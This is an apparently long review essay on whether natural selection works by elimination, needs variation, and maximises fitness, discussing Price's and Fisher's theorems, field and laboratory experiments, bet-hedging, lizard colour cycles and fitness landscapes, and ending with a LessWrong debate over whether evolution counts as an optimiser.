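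### Adaptation without a population

Sober and Neander were discussing populations that reproduce. Rudy Arthur, a computer scientist at the University of Exeter, argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that neither a population nor reproduction is necessary for adaptation. Arthur starts from Richard Dawkins's example of a combination lock, which is a single object with no offspring. The lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Guessing the whole combination at random once per second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes when the letters must be found in a set order, and about a minute and a half when they can be found in any order.

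A large population cannot make up for the lack of accumulation either. A billion locks making a billion random guesses each would probably match a sequence of only about 12 letters. The right combination stands for some complex trait that did evolve. Arthur is asking how long chance would have taken to produce that trait, and does not think that evolution aims at a target.

Arthur gives three conditions for cumulative selection. A thing's features must vary at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must not be so great that it destroys earlier progress. Arthur's formula for the lock gives a limit on this variation when the letters have to come right in order. If each correct wheel has more than about a 4 per cent chance of being spun again in each round, the search loses letters too fast to finish. In a population, inheritance keeps this loss low.

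The need for new variation also separates cumulative selection from simple elimination. Pouring gravel through a series of ever finer sieves leaves the same grains as using only the finest sieve, because no new grains appear between sieves. Arthur also counts the purest form of Doolittle's selection by survival, in which things neither reproduce nor change, as simple elimination.

Arthur's clearest living example is Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that covers about 40 hectares. It is a single organism, with many trunks growing from one root system. Old trunks die, and new ones come up within 30 or 40 metres of existing ones. Trunks last longer where the soil is good and fewer animals graze, so the grove gradually becomes denser there. If new trunks could come up anywhere, they would reach good soil only by luck, and the improvement would not accumulate.

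One could object that Pando's trunks are themselves a population and that new trunks are their offspring. Godfrey-Smith has treated growth as a form of reproduction, while Arthur prefers to keep the two words apart. This is partly a dispute about words, but on either description a living organism becomes better suited to its surroundings because some of its parts outlast others. So it is not true that only populations of separate organisms can adapt. (Training, likewise, changes one and the same neural network.)

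Arthur says that a single fruit fly does not undergo cumulative selection on its genes, because its genome hardly changes during its life. The same is true of a wolf. Claim 2 therefore holds for most animals because their genes hardly change, not because selection can never improve an individual thing.

With exceptions such as Pando, selection doesn't improve living organisms, but it can greatly change what later ones are likely to be. In the example of the two mutations, an animal born at the start had a one in a trillion chance of having both. Once A has spread, the chance is one in a million. If the pair is useful enough to spread as well, nearly every newborn inherits both, even though no animal gained a mutation because selection favoured it.

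## Why selection depends on variation within a population

Claim 3 of the elimination argument is that populations adapt through the variety of their members, and not through one best type. An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes the need for variety exact:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is the value of a trait in each parent, w is the number of offspring the parent leaves, and a bar marks the population's average. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and it is zero if all parents have the same z. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. This term is zero if offspring always match their parents.

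For the wolves, let z be 1 for a long-legged wolf and 0 for a short-legged one, so that the average of z is p, the share of wolves with long legs. With fitnesses of 1.2 and 1.0 and perfect inheritance, the equation becomes

Δp = 0.2 p(1 − p) / (1 + 0.2p).

When the two types are equally common, the long-legged share rises by 0.05/1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points, in one generation. When 99 per cent of the wolves have long legs, it rises by less than 0.2 points. Long legs are just as useful, but few wolves lack them. The share takes 24 generations to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and another 13 to reach 99. Selection on leg length stops once every wolf has long legs, however large the advantage.

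*Selection As Noisy Channel*, an essay on selection and information theory, reaches the same figures by multiplying each type's share by its fitness and dividing by the average fitness. It notes that this calculation is also Bayes' theorem, the rule for adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses given evidence. The comparison helps to explain why variety matters, because selection cannot increase the share of a type that is absent from the population, just as evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero.

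The last term of Price's equation matters when inheritance is imperfect. Suppose one in ten of the long-legged wolves' cubs has short legs. When the two types are equally common, the covariance is still 0.05, but the last term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, so the long-legged share falls by 0.9 percentage points in the next generation even though selection favours long legs. The share eventually settles at 40 per cent. Imperfect inheritance makes the population less well adapted, but it also keeps both types in the population.

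### What restores variation

If selection uses up the variation it works on, something has to replace it, and the ultimate source is mutation. *Selection As Noisy Channel* explains that without mutation, chance alone would eventually leave a single version of every gene. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, and the essay holds that selection mostly removes them. This supports the weaker version of claim 1, that selection works mostly by elimination.

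Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, makes new combinations out of existing variants. Suppose ten genes each have a better and a worse version, each animal carries one copy of each gene, and both versions are equally common. Only one animal in 1,024 has all ten better versions, so a population of 500 may well contain none. If selection raises the frequency of each better version to 80 per cent, about 54 animals in 500 will have all ten. Selection and recombination can therefore produce combinations that were absent from the original population, without any new mutations.

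Migrants also bring in variants from elsewhere, although these may be poorly suited to their new surroundings. Changing conditions can preserve variants that are already present. *A cosmopolitan inversion facilitates seasonal adaptation in overwintering Drosophila* describes how a population may keep a variant that helps in one environment and harms in another. A fruit fly population goes through several seasonal changes a year, over about 15 generations. But alternating conditions do not always preserve both variants. In the simplest case, where offspring are copies of a single parent, a variant that does even slightly better over the whole cycle will eventually replace the other.

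Variation can also survive long periods of selection in constant conditions. *Beyond fixation* (Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) studied ten laboratory populations of fruit flies kept on a ten-day breeding cycle, which favours early reproduction. The oldest had been on this cycle for about 1,200 generations, and all ten had lost much of their genetic variety. When the researchers switched them to a 28-day cycle, the flies came to develop and age like populations that had long bred late within about 65 generations, and their genetic variety increased.

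At 38,227 of the sites in the genome that responded, ordinary sequencing had found only one version in all ten starting populations. By generation 65 the missing version had appeared at each of these sites in at least six of the ten, at an average frequency of 25 per cent. Much deeper sequencing of one starting population found rare versions at many sites that had seemed uniform. Arnold and colleagues argue that mutation could not have produced the same changes in so many small populations so quickly, and that accidental mixing of the stocks is implausible. They conclude that selection was keeping the rare versions, and their working hypothesis is that it did so because genes that help at one stage of life do harm at another.

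### Following a lasting change

Standing variation is the heritable variation that a population already has when conditions change. It lets a population adapt much faster than new mutation does. Suppose a population has 1,000 births per generation, and a mutation that gives a 10 per cent advantage occurs in one in a million births. The mutation will arise about once in a thousand generations, and because most new copies soon disappear, more than 5,000 generations will usually pass before one establishes itself. If 5 per cent of the population already carry the variant, it will reach 50 per cent in about 31 generations.

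Rudman, Greenblum and colleagues (2022), in *Direct observation of adaptive tracking on ecological time scales in Drosophila*, observed adaptation in ten outdoor cages in Pennsylvania. In July 2014 they stocked each cage with 1,000 fruit flies from a mixed population bred from 80 inbred strains. No flies could enter or leave, and numbers grew to as many as 100,000 per cage before the first hard frost in November. At intervals the researchers took eggs from the cages, raised the flies indoors for three generations and measured six traits, so that any differences would be inherited rather than caused by the weather outdoors.

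All six traits evolved in parallel across the cages, by an average of 23 per cent per interval of one to four generations. The number of eggs the flies laid rose by an average of 61 per cent per interval. Two traits, speed of development and resistance to drying out, changed direction during the season. Later selection undid part of the early change in resistance to drying out, so that trait changed less over the whole experiment than in the first ten days. Some of the early change was probably adaptation to life outdoors, but that cannot account for the later reversals.

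The researchers also followed the frequencies of gene variants at 1.9 million sites. To rule out chance, they identified variants that had shifted in the same direction in nine cages and checked whether they had done so in the tenth. In the first three intervals, they had in 28 of 30 tests. Separate populations could hardly have acquired the same new mutations within ten generations, so selection must have acted on variants that the founding flies already carried.

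Wild flies show similar changes. *Broad geographic sampling reveals the shared basis and environmental correlates* compares flies caught early and late in the season at 20 places and finds parallel genetic shifts across North America and Europe. *Drosophila melanogaster pigmentation demonstrates adaptive phenotypic parallelism over multiple spatiotemporal scales* reports that abdomen colour evolved in parallel in outdoor cages in fewer than 15 generations. Colour also varied with latitude and season in the wild, but largely different genes were involved in each case. A population with enough genetic variation may therefore be able to evolve the same trait through different genes.

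Olazcuaga, Lincke and colleagues (2023), in *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue*, tested whether such variety also helps a population to survive, using 80 populations of red flour beetles. They had reduced 57 of these to two beetles for one generation and to two or six for the next, then let them grow again for six generations. The other 23 came straight from a large, diverse population. Each experimental population began with about 100 beetles and had to live for six generations on a poor diet, mostly corn flour.

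| History of the population | Populations | Died out | Offspring per adult at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always large and diverse | 23 | 0 (0%) | 2.57 |
| Reduced to two, then six | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 1.70 |
| Reduced to two, twice | 34 | 8 (23.5%) | 1.87 |

The last column covers only the populations that survived. The diverse populations did better on both measures, but their greater variation may not be the only reason. Beetles descended from a single pair are also inbred, and inbreeding lowers fertility and survival even when a population doesn't need to adapt. Olazcuaga and colleagues say that their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

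*The power of evolutionary rescue is constrained by genetic load* describes an earlier experiment with the same species that tested adaptation more directly. Researchers prevented some populations from evolving by replacing every beetle, each generation, with one from a large population living in the original surroundings. The populations that could evolve died out less often, and for four or five generations they were also larger, but then their performance declined. Mixing the surviving populations restored it. This suggests that harmful variants had become common by chance, so small populations may deteriorate even after adapting quickly.

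### How much variation wild populations have

Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, measured the variation that selection depends on in wild populations. They combined long-term studies of 19 populations of birds and mammals, with records of 249,430 animals. They counted each animal's lifetime offspring, recording zero for the many that died young. They then compared relatives to estimate the additive genetic variance in relative fitness, which is the part of the variation in breeding success that parents pass on.

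This variance is also the proportion by which selection alone would raise average fitness in one generation, according to a theorem of Fisher's. It averaged 0.185 (18.5 per cent) across the populations, twice the average of earlier estimates. The evidence that it was above zero was clear in about half of them. None of the populations grew at close to the predicted rate, so other processes, such as harmful mutations, the arrival of less well-adapted animals or worsening conditions, must have cancelled the gains.

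Only about 3 per cent of the variation in breeding success was heritable on average, and in 11 of the 19 populations the figure was below 1 per cent. This fits den Boer's view that animals live or die largely by luck. But breeding success varies so much in the wild that even a small heritable part can matter. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that a trait with a heritability of 0.3 could change by at most 0.24 standard deviations per generation, about four times the change from culling the worst tenth in the earlier example. However, biologists rarely observe rates above 0.03 in wild populations.

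Other studies have found less additive genetic variance in fitness. In McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014), *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, a population of red squirrels had hardly any, as expected if strong selection had already used it up. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, estimated it at effectively zero in about 6,000 common terns, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a useful amount. By contrast, *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated* reports a heritability of 0.25 for the lifetime breeding success of wild female baboons. The baboons changed more slowly than this predicts, perhaps because changes in their environment hid the genetic trend, or because relatives share social advantages that look like inherited ones. The amount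 of usable variation differs a great deal between populations, and these methods do not measure it very precisely.

### Spreading the risk

Standing variation helps a population adapt to a change that lasts for some generations. If conditions keep switching unpredictably, selection may only adapt the population to conditions that have already passed. Variation can still help through what den Boer, in a 1968 paper, called the "spreading of risk". He thought that if animals differ and live in different places, the same bad year will not harm them all. Ecologists at the time disagreed about what keeps animal numbers stable. According to the preface to den Boer and Gradwell's *Dynamics of Populations* (1971), some emphasised crowding, which limits growth when animals are numerous, while others emphasised differences between places and times.

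Suppose that one form of a plant multiplies by 2.0 in wet years and by 0.4 in dry years, and that another form does the reverse. Over one wet and one dry year, either form multiplies by 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8. After ten alternating years, a lineage of only one form has shrunk to 0.8⁵, or about a third of its original size. But a genotype (a genetic make-up) whose seeds always produce half of each form multiplies every year by the average of 2.0 and 0.4, which is 1.2. After ten years it has grown to 1.2¹⁰, or about six times its original size.

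A mixture of the two pure lineages does not grow like this. If it starts with 50 plants of each form, a wet year leaves 100 of the wet-year form and 20 of the other. Five-sixths of the plants then have the wrong form for the dry year that follows, which leaves 40 of each. The total has gone from 100 to 120 to 80, and after ten years it too is down to a third of its starting size. The mixture fluctuates less from year to year than a pure lineage, which may save it from a single disaster but does not improve its long-run growth. The mixed genotype does better because each year's survivors, whichever form they have, produce both forms again.

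The pure lineages shrink although their average multiplication rate is also 1.2. Growth over many years depends on the geometric mean, which is the root of the yearly rates multiplied together. For a pure lineage this is √0.8, or 0.89. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) defines bet-hedging as a strategy that raises the geometric mean while lowering the ordinary, arithmetic mean. By this definition the mixed genotype is not yet a bet-hedger, because its arithmetic mean is no lower than that of the pure lineages. But suppose that making both forms reduces its offspring by 5 per cent. Its yearly rate then falls to 1.14, below the arithmetic mean of the pure lineages, and it still grows almost fourfold in ten years.

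Haaland and colleagues call this diversifying bet-hedging. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual does moderately well in all conditions, so no variety is necessary. Selection favours the diversifying kind only if conditions vary enough. Suppose, for example, that the best flowering date changes from year to year, and that fitness falls along a bell-shaped curve on either side of it. In earlier theoretical work that they cite, selection favours varied offspring only if the best date typically moves by more than the width of that curve, measured from its peak to the point where fitness is about 61 per cent of its maximum. Otherwise, selection favours uniform offspring. An organism that can tell what conditions are coming usually does better by responding to them, for instance through learning, than by hedging.

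According to *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, biologists often invoke bet-hedging to explain any variation in a trait, without checking whether the variation makes the genotype's success steadier at the expense of average fitness. McEnany and Good (2026), in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, show mathematically that in large populations, where many mutations compete at once, a specialist mutation can beat one with a higher geometric mean fitness. While conditions suit the specialist, it becomes common enough to pick up further helpful mutations, which help it survive when conditions change.

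### Chance and over-strong selection

Variation does not help selection if chance, rather than fitness, determines which variants spread. *Selection As Noisy Channel* compares selection to a message that the environment sends to the population over a noisy line. The noise is drift, the random change in a type's share of the population that occurs because each generation is a limited sample of the possible offspring. In a population of N breeding individuals, drift typically moves a share p by √(p(1 − p)/N) per generation, while a small advantage s moves it by about s × p(1 − p).

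With 10,000 individuals, equal shares and a 1 per cent advantage, drift moves the share by 0.5 percentage points in one generation and selection by only 0.25. As in the culling example, selection has the larger effect over time, adding about 23 points in a hundred generations, compared with typically about 5 from drift. The essay puts the limit of what selection can act on at roughly N × s = 1, which here means an advantage of 0.01 per cent. This limit allows for accumulation over many generations. In a single generation, an advantage would have to be about 2 per cent for selection to match drift.

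The essay also uses a calculation by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane to argue that selection can improve only a few genes at a time. While a better variant spreads, the population reproduces less than it would if every member already had it. Whatever the size of the advantage, the total shortfall is −ln p₀, where p₀ is the variant's initial share. For a variant that starts at 1 per cent, this is 4.6 generations' worth of reproduction. The essay concludes that most genetic variation must be neutral, meaning that it makes no difference on which selection can act. But the shortfalls for different genes need not add up, because the death of one animal with several poor variants removes them all at once. Even so, much of the variety in a population may have little to do with adaptation.

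Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, found that stricter selection can increase the effect of noise. In their mathematical model, each individual has an inherited quality and a visible performance, which is the quality plus random luck. The best performers become the parents of the next generation, and their offspring inherit the quality, with small mutations, but not the luck. Allowing fewer individuals to breed speeds up improvement only up to a point. Beyond that point improvement slows, because the few that breed are selected mainly for their luck and the population loses many of its best genotypes.

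In the earlier calculations with the breeder's equation, stricter selection always produced more improvement, but those calculations held variation constant. In this model, variation can run out. The researchers connect their result with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also found that less luck does not always mean less genetic variety, which was lowest near the point where improvement was fastest and higher on either side of it.

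The model has only one trait under selection and a sharp cutoff for breeding, so we cannot infer from it how often natural selection is too strict. It does weaken one objection to elimination, that breeding from the very best must always work better than removing the worst.

### Variety and optimisation

Every search needs candidates that differ, even if it should settle on a single best answer, so selection's dependence on variation does not show that it isn't optimisation. A chess program that considered only one move would have nothing to choose between, and a model learns little from reinforcement learning if all its sampled answers earn the same reward. A breeder who wants heavier cattle needs cattle of different weights, yet is clearly trying to improve the herd.

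Selection also seldom favours variety itself. In Rudman and colleagues' cages, it favoured particular variants at particular times, which was possible because the founding flies varied. Even the bet-hedging plant is a poor example of adaptation without a best type, because producing both forms is the best thing a genotype can do in those conditions. If the bet-hedging genotype starts out as common as each of the two pure lineages, it makes up about 90 per cent of all the plants after ten alternating years, although the plants still come in two forms.

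Claim 3 is therefore correct that populations adapt through variety, but incorrect that this is an alternative to the spread of a best type. The strongest support for the claim comes from cases where selection maintains several variants, as Arnold and colleagues believe it did in their flies. For example, if each variant does well only while it is rare, none can take over completely, and there may be no single best type for the population to reach.

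## Whether selection maximises anything

Claim 4 of the elimination argument is that selection maximises nothing. This seems odd at first, because fitter types spread by definition, so one would expect a population's average fitness to rise. In 1930, Ronald Fisher seemed to have proved that it does.

### Fisher's theorem

Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" concerns the additive genetic variance in fitness, which Bonnet and colleagues estimated for wild animals. For a population with separate generations, the theorem is

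Δw̄ = V / w̄,

where w̄ is average fitness, Δw̄ is its change in one generation and V is the variance. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness apparently cannot fall. The geneticist Sewall Wright took the theorem to support his own picture of evolution, in which a population climbs a landscape whose height stands for average fitness. Fisher rejected this reading, and in 1941 constructed an example in which selection lowers average fitness.

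George Price suggested in 1972 how Fisher could hold both views. On Price's reading, the theorem's Δw̄ is only part of the change in mean fitness. As Birch explains, it is the change that would occur if each gene variant kept its initial average effect on fitness. Those effects often shift as the population changes, and the theorem leaves out the resulting change in mean fitness.

Selection can lower a population's average number of offspring, as a game called the prisoner's dilemma shows. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. Suppose that animals meet at random, that the payoffs are numbers of offspring, and that offspring behave like their single parent. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator leaves 3x offspring on average and a defector leaves 1 +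 4x, which is always more. Defectors therefore spread, and the population's average, 1 + 3x − x², falls from 3 towards 1. If 1 per cent of the animals defect at first, about three-quarters defect after ten generations, when the average is 1.7, and nearly all defect after thirteen.

Fisher's theorem is true at every step of this decline. When half the animals defect, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the average is 2.25 and the variance 0.5625. The theorem gives a gain of 0.5625/2.25, or 0.25. The defectors' share rises to two-thirds, and if each type still left as many offspring as before, the average would be 2.5. But because there are now fewer cooperators, cooperators leave 1 offspring and defectors 2.33, and the average drops to 1.89.

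Biologists disagree about whether the gain of 0.25 is selection's own contribution. Steven Frank and Alan Grafen treat it that way. Birch agrees with Warren Ewens that it is not, because selection also causes the shift that the theorem leaves out. In the example, cooperators became scarce because selection removed them. Samir Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the other genes and organisms that a gene meets. Birch replies that in cases like this one selection cannot act without changing that environment, so the suggestion only repeats the claim that average fitness rises when it does not.

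Birch is right that we cannot use the theorem to predict where a population will end up. It does show that selection always shifts the population towards the heritable types that are doing better at the time. The gains per generation that Bonnet and colleagues calculated are partial changes of this sort, which is one reason the populations did not have to grow as fast as predicted.

### Average fitness and individual fitness

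Birch separates four meanings of "selection maximises fitness". Two are about a population's average fitness: that it is at a maximum whenever the population is stable, and that selection reliably raises it when the population is not stable. The other two are about individuals: that a population is stable when every organism has the fittest phenotype available to it, and that selection reliably moves populations towards such a state.

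The claims about average fitness hold in a simple case, where fitness depends on a single gene and only through survival, mating is random, and a type's fitness does not depend on how common it is. The gene behind sickle-cell anaemia roughly meets these conditions. One copy of the sickle variant protects against malaria, and two copies cause the anaemia. If people with no copy have 90 per cent of the fitness of people with one, and people with two have 20 per cent, selection holds the variant at 11 per cent of all copies of the gene. Average fitness is then 91 per cent of the fittest type's, and no other frequency would make it higher.

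Yet only about a fifth of the people in this population are of the best type. The share cannot be higher, because parents who each carry one copy can have children with none, one or two. Average fitness is at its maximum even though most individuals' fitness is not. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, average fitness is as low as it can go once everyone defects. Each animal is still doing the best it can given what the others do, since a lone cooperator would get nothing.

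If fitness depends on two or more genes, the claims about average fitness can fail even when a type's fitness does not depend on its frequency. P. A. P. Moran showed this with a two-gene model in 1964. A variant may help the animals that currently carry it, but recombination can later place it beside other variants with which it works badly. Selection makes the variant more common because of its present effects, and the next generation may be less fit on average.

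Many ecologists would accept losing the claims about average fitness, because their predictions concern individuals. Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, illustrates the difference with zebras. Suppose lions find herds by looking for dust and then chase the slow zebras, and fast zebras kick up more dust. Fast zebras always do better than slow ones in the same herd, so they replace them, but every zebra becomes less safe as the fast ones spread. According to Sober, optimality in biology means only that the fittest of the available phenotypes evolves, and this can happen while fitness falls.

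Sober lists several things that can prevent even that, including chance in small populations, too little time, and patterns of inheritance like that of the sickle-cell gene. He compares selection to gravity, which pulls on both a feather and a bowling ball, though only the ball falls nearly as it would in a vacuum. Biologists have to find out by observation whether a given trait evolved nearly as it would have under selection alone.

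### Lizards that go round in circles

In some populations, the direction of selection can change as selection makes some traits more common, and the population can return to where it began.

The best-known example is the side-blotched lizard of the western United States, which the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described in 1996. Males come in three types with different throat colours. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow-throated males hold no territory, look like females, and mate secretly in other males' territories. Orange males can displace blue ones, yellow males get past the overstretched orange ones, and blue males keep the yellow ones out. Each type can therefore spread when the type it beats is common. Over six years in the field, the shares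 of the three types rose and fell in turn, as Sinervo and Lively's model predicted.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, each male leaves one offspring, plus 0.2 times the share of the type he beats, minus 0.2 times the share of the type that beats him. If 70 per cent of the males are blue, 20 per cent orange and 10 per cent yellow, then the orange males leave 1.12 offspring, the blue 0.98 and the yellow 0.90. Orange spreads, then yellow, then blue, and selection continues in this way indefinitely. Average fitness, however, is exactly 1 whatever the shares are, because every gain by one type is a loss to another.

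The table sets out how Birch's four claims fare in the three examples, with the numbers given above.

| Claim | Sickle-cell gene | Prisoner's dilemma | Three types of lizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fitness is at a maximum when the population is stable | Yes | No | No |
| Selection raises average fitness | Yes | No | No |
| The population is stable when every individual has its best available phenotype | No | Yes | No |
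| Selection moves the population towards that state | No | Yes | No |

No row has a "yes" in every column, so none of the four is a general law. But the first two columns show that selection can maximise something, and anyone defending claim 4 has to explain those two columns as well as the lizards.

### Organisms as if they were choosing

Grafen has made the most sustained attempt to defend a general principle of maximisation. Ecologists often ask what an animal would do if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, and then find that real animals do something close to that. Grafen's "Formal Darwinism" project is meant to justify this approach mathematically.

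He borrows his description of choice from economics, where a rational agent has a set of options and picks the one that scores highest on some quantity. For Grafen, the options are the phenotypes an organism could have, and the quantity is its expected number of offspring relative to the population's average. He then uses the Price equation to prove four links between this picture and changes in gene frequencies:

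1. If every organism has the best phenotype available, selection changes nothing, and no available alternative would spread if it appeared.
2. If all the organisms fall short of the best by the same amount, selection changes nothing for now, but a better phenotype would spread.
3. If some do better than others, each gene variant changes in frequency according to how closely it goes with success.
4. If selection changes nothing and no alternative would spread, every organism has the best phenotype available.

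In 2006 Grafen extended the links to animals that help or harm one another, replacing the number of offspring with inclusive fitness. Full siblings share on average half of the genes that vary within the population. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sibling can raise three more therefore gains 3 × ½ − 1, or half an offspring, in inclusive fitness. Grafen concludes that there is "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization".

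Birch accepts the proofs but not this conclusion. The links describe a state in which selection changes nothing and no alternative would spread, but such a state need not be stable. Suppose that only animals with one copy each of variants A and B have the best phenotype, and that every animal in the population has one of each. By the first link, selection changes nothing. But a quarter of their offspring will have two copies of A and another quarter two copies of B, so half of the next generation will have a worse phenotype. Conversely, the sickle-cell population is stable although most people in it do not have the best phenotype. Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases and grants that they may cast doubt on the links' value.

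The links also hold at every stage of a cycle. Orange lizards spread when they do better than blue ones, as the third link requires, but the links don't imply that a series of such changes leads to any particular end state. Grafen's proofs assume that fitness does not depend on the frequency of other types. Andy Gardner and John Welch have proposed dropping this assumption by counting the make-up of the population as part of the environment. Under their proposal, an organism can be the best possible in one generation and not in the next, even though it has not changed.

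A different defence looks to the long run. Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar, which makes several temporary stops before the last one. The sickle-cell population is at a temporary stop, because a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would spread and set it moving again. At the last stop, every organism is doing the best it can given what the others do. Birch's objection is that the population gets there only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations turn up, which theory alone cannot promise. (Grafen's own framework is no help, since it assumes that there are no mutations.)

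Birch advises starting from the fact that some traits come close to the best available. The conditions for maximisation must have held, at least roughly, while those traits evolved. Biologists can try to work out what those conditions are and then look for them in the history of particular traits.

### When there is a fixed quantity to maximise

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, had already found an exact condition of this kind. They start from the growth rate of a rare new type in the environment created by the existing population. The type can spread if this rate is positive and dies out if it is negative. They then ask when evolution always maximises some fixed score for traits, whatever limits there are on which traits can arise.

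They conclude that such a score exists if and only if the traits affect the sign of the growth rate through a single number, and a higher number is better in every environment that the population can produce. This is equivalent to requiring that the environment also acts through a single number, which measures its quality. Evolution then maximises the score and, by doing so, minimises the quality of the environment. Metz and colleagues call this minimisation a *Verelendung* principle, from the German for impoverishment.

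One of their examples is a population of birds that compete for nest sites. Each spring, the birds that survived the winter are given sites at random. Only birds with a site breed, and the rest are lost from the population. Suppose there are 100 sites, half of all birds survive the winter, and each breeding bird raises two young. The population settles at 150 birds in spring, of which two-thirds find a site. A new type that gathers more food and raises three young grows by a third per year at first and takes over. Spring numbers then rise to 200, and only half of the birds find a site. On average, each bird still only replaces itself, so selection has maximised the number of young per nest without raising mean fitness.

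What selection maximises also depends on how crowding harms the population. In another of their models, an animal that matures at age T produces T − 1 offspring a year from then on, so waiting makes it more fertile but also more likely to die before it breeds. Without crowding, the yearly death rate is 0.25 for the young and 0.5 for adults. If crowding kills only adults, selection maximises the number of offspring in a lifetime, and the best age to mature is 5. If crowding raises the death rate by the same amount at every age, selection maximises the rate at which the type would grow without crowding, and the best age is about 3.6. Predicting the age at maturity therefore requires knowing which measure of fitness selection maximises.

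Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, give a simple test for cases where no such score exists. A single cycle like the lizards' is enough to rule out a score, because orange would have to score higher than blue, blue higher than yellow, and yellow higher than orange, which is impossible. Two types that can each spread when rare also rule it out, since each would have to score higher than the other. The discussion of variety ended with this second case, in which selection maintains several variants and none is best.

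The prisoner's dilemma passes the test because defectors can always invade cooperators, but cooperators can never invade defectors. Selection therefore maximises defection. Average fitness falls as defectors spread, so selection can have a direction even when that direction is bad for the population.

Metz and colleagues call the condition "a rather special property" and suspect that it is common in published models mainly because of how biologists build them. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) likewise report that recent work has found evolution to optimise only rarely, from populations up to ecosystems. Yet predictions based on optimisation often succeed. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that this is because biologists usually measure the environment first and then ask which trait would do best in it. At the end point of evolution, the trait that is present is the best one for the environment it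 has helped to create, so the prediction is correct. The method fails when the environment is what we want to predict, for example when a new fishing policy changes both the fish and the conditions they live in.

### Peaks that are too far away

Even where the environment is fixed and a type's fitness does not depend on the other types, selection may fail to bring a population to a fitness peak.

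The familiar worry is that a population will get stuck on a low peak. Whether a mutation helps often depends on which other mutations are already present, and when a population needs two changes at once, either one alone may do harm. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which Daniel Weinreich and others studied five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The five can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. But larger studies have found some landscapes with many peaks on which populations can still reach high ones easily.

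Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, raised a less familiar worry, that even the nearest peak may be too many steps away. If each mutation is either always helpful or always harmful, each gene has to change at most once, so a population that differs from the peak in 120 genes gets there in at most 120 steps. But if genes interact, a change that helps now may have to be undone and remade many times. Kaznatcheev showed that on some landscapes, the length of every uphill route from some starting points grows exponentially with the number of genes. Other landscapes have only one peak and a short route to it from everywhere, but a population that takes helpful mutations as they come will usually follow a very long route instead.

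One of these landscapes needs only 120 genes. Even if a new helpful mutation took over the whole population every second, the climb would take longer than the time since the Big Bang.

Kaznatcheev also proved that no process can quickly find a peak on every landscape of a certain common type, even with sex, large populations or some undiscovered mechanism, provided that some search problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. These results describe the worst case. Srivastava and colleagues warn against applying them to nature, because nobody knows whether real landscapes resemble the worst case, and the models leave out a great deal of biology.

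If some real landscapes are like this, the consequences for claim 4 are mixed. Populations on them would seldom be at a maximum, which counts against the idea that selection has finished improving most traits, but their fitness would keep rising for as long as the environment stayed the same. *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (Kaznatcheev) presents this as a possible explanation of how evolution can keep improving organisms indefinitely in an unchanging environment. Such a process is a very clear case of optimisation, even though it maximises nothing in the sense of reaching a maximum.

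### The same dispute among AI researchers

On LessWrong, Stephen Fowler argued that evolution does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, although they count it as one. The definition requires an objective represented inside the system. Fitness is not written down anywhere in nature, unlike the loss that a programmer specifies for training a network. Evolution's apparent objective also changes with the population. Fowler compared this to a theme park ride in which an artificial river runs in a loop. The water pushes a float forwards at every point, as if it were going downhill, but a closed loop cannot run downhill all the way round. His example from nature was the side-blotched lizard.

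The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that none of this affects the arguments in which people use evolution as an example. Some algorithms never compute the objective that they optimise. One of them repeatedly replaces a number y with

y × (1.5 − x y²/2).

With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, the rule gives 0.472, then 0.498, then 0.49998, approaching 1/√4 = 0.5. It improves the guess each time without calculating how far off the guess is. Byrnes saw no reason to care whether a process calculates its objective or makes the improvement directly.

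Byrnes gave AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, as an example of a moving target. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so the best way to play kept changing during training. One could say that the objective was always checkmate and only the means changed, but evolution's objective could equally be said to be always inclusive genetic fitness. AlphaZero became very strong instead of going round in circles, though nothing in the set-up guaranteed this. Another reader added that some pairs of networks trained against each other do go round in circles. For example, when one network produces images and the other learns to spot them as fakes, the first may switch from one kind of image to the next until it is back at the start.

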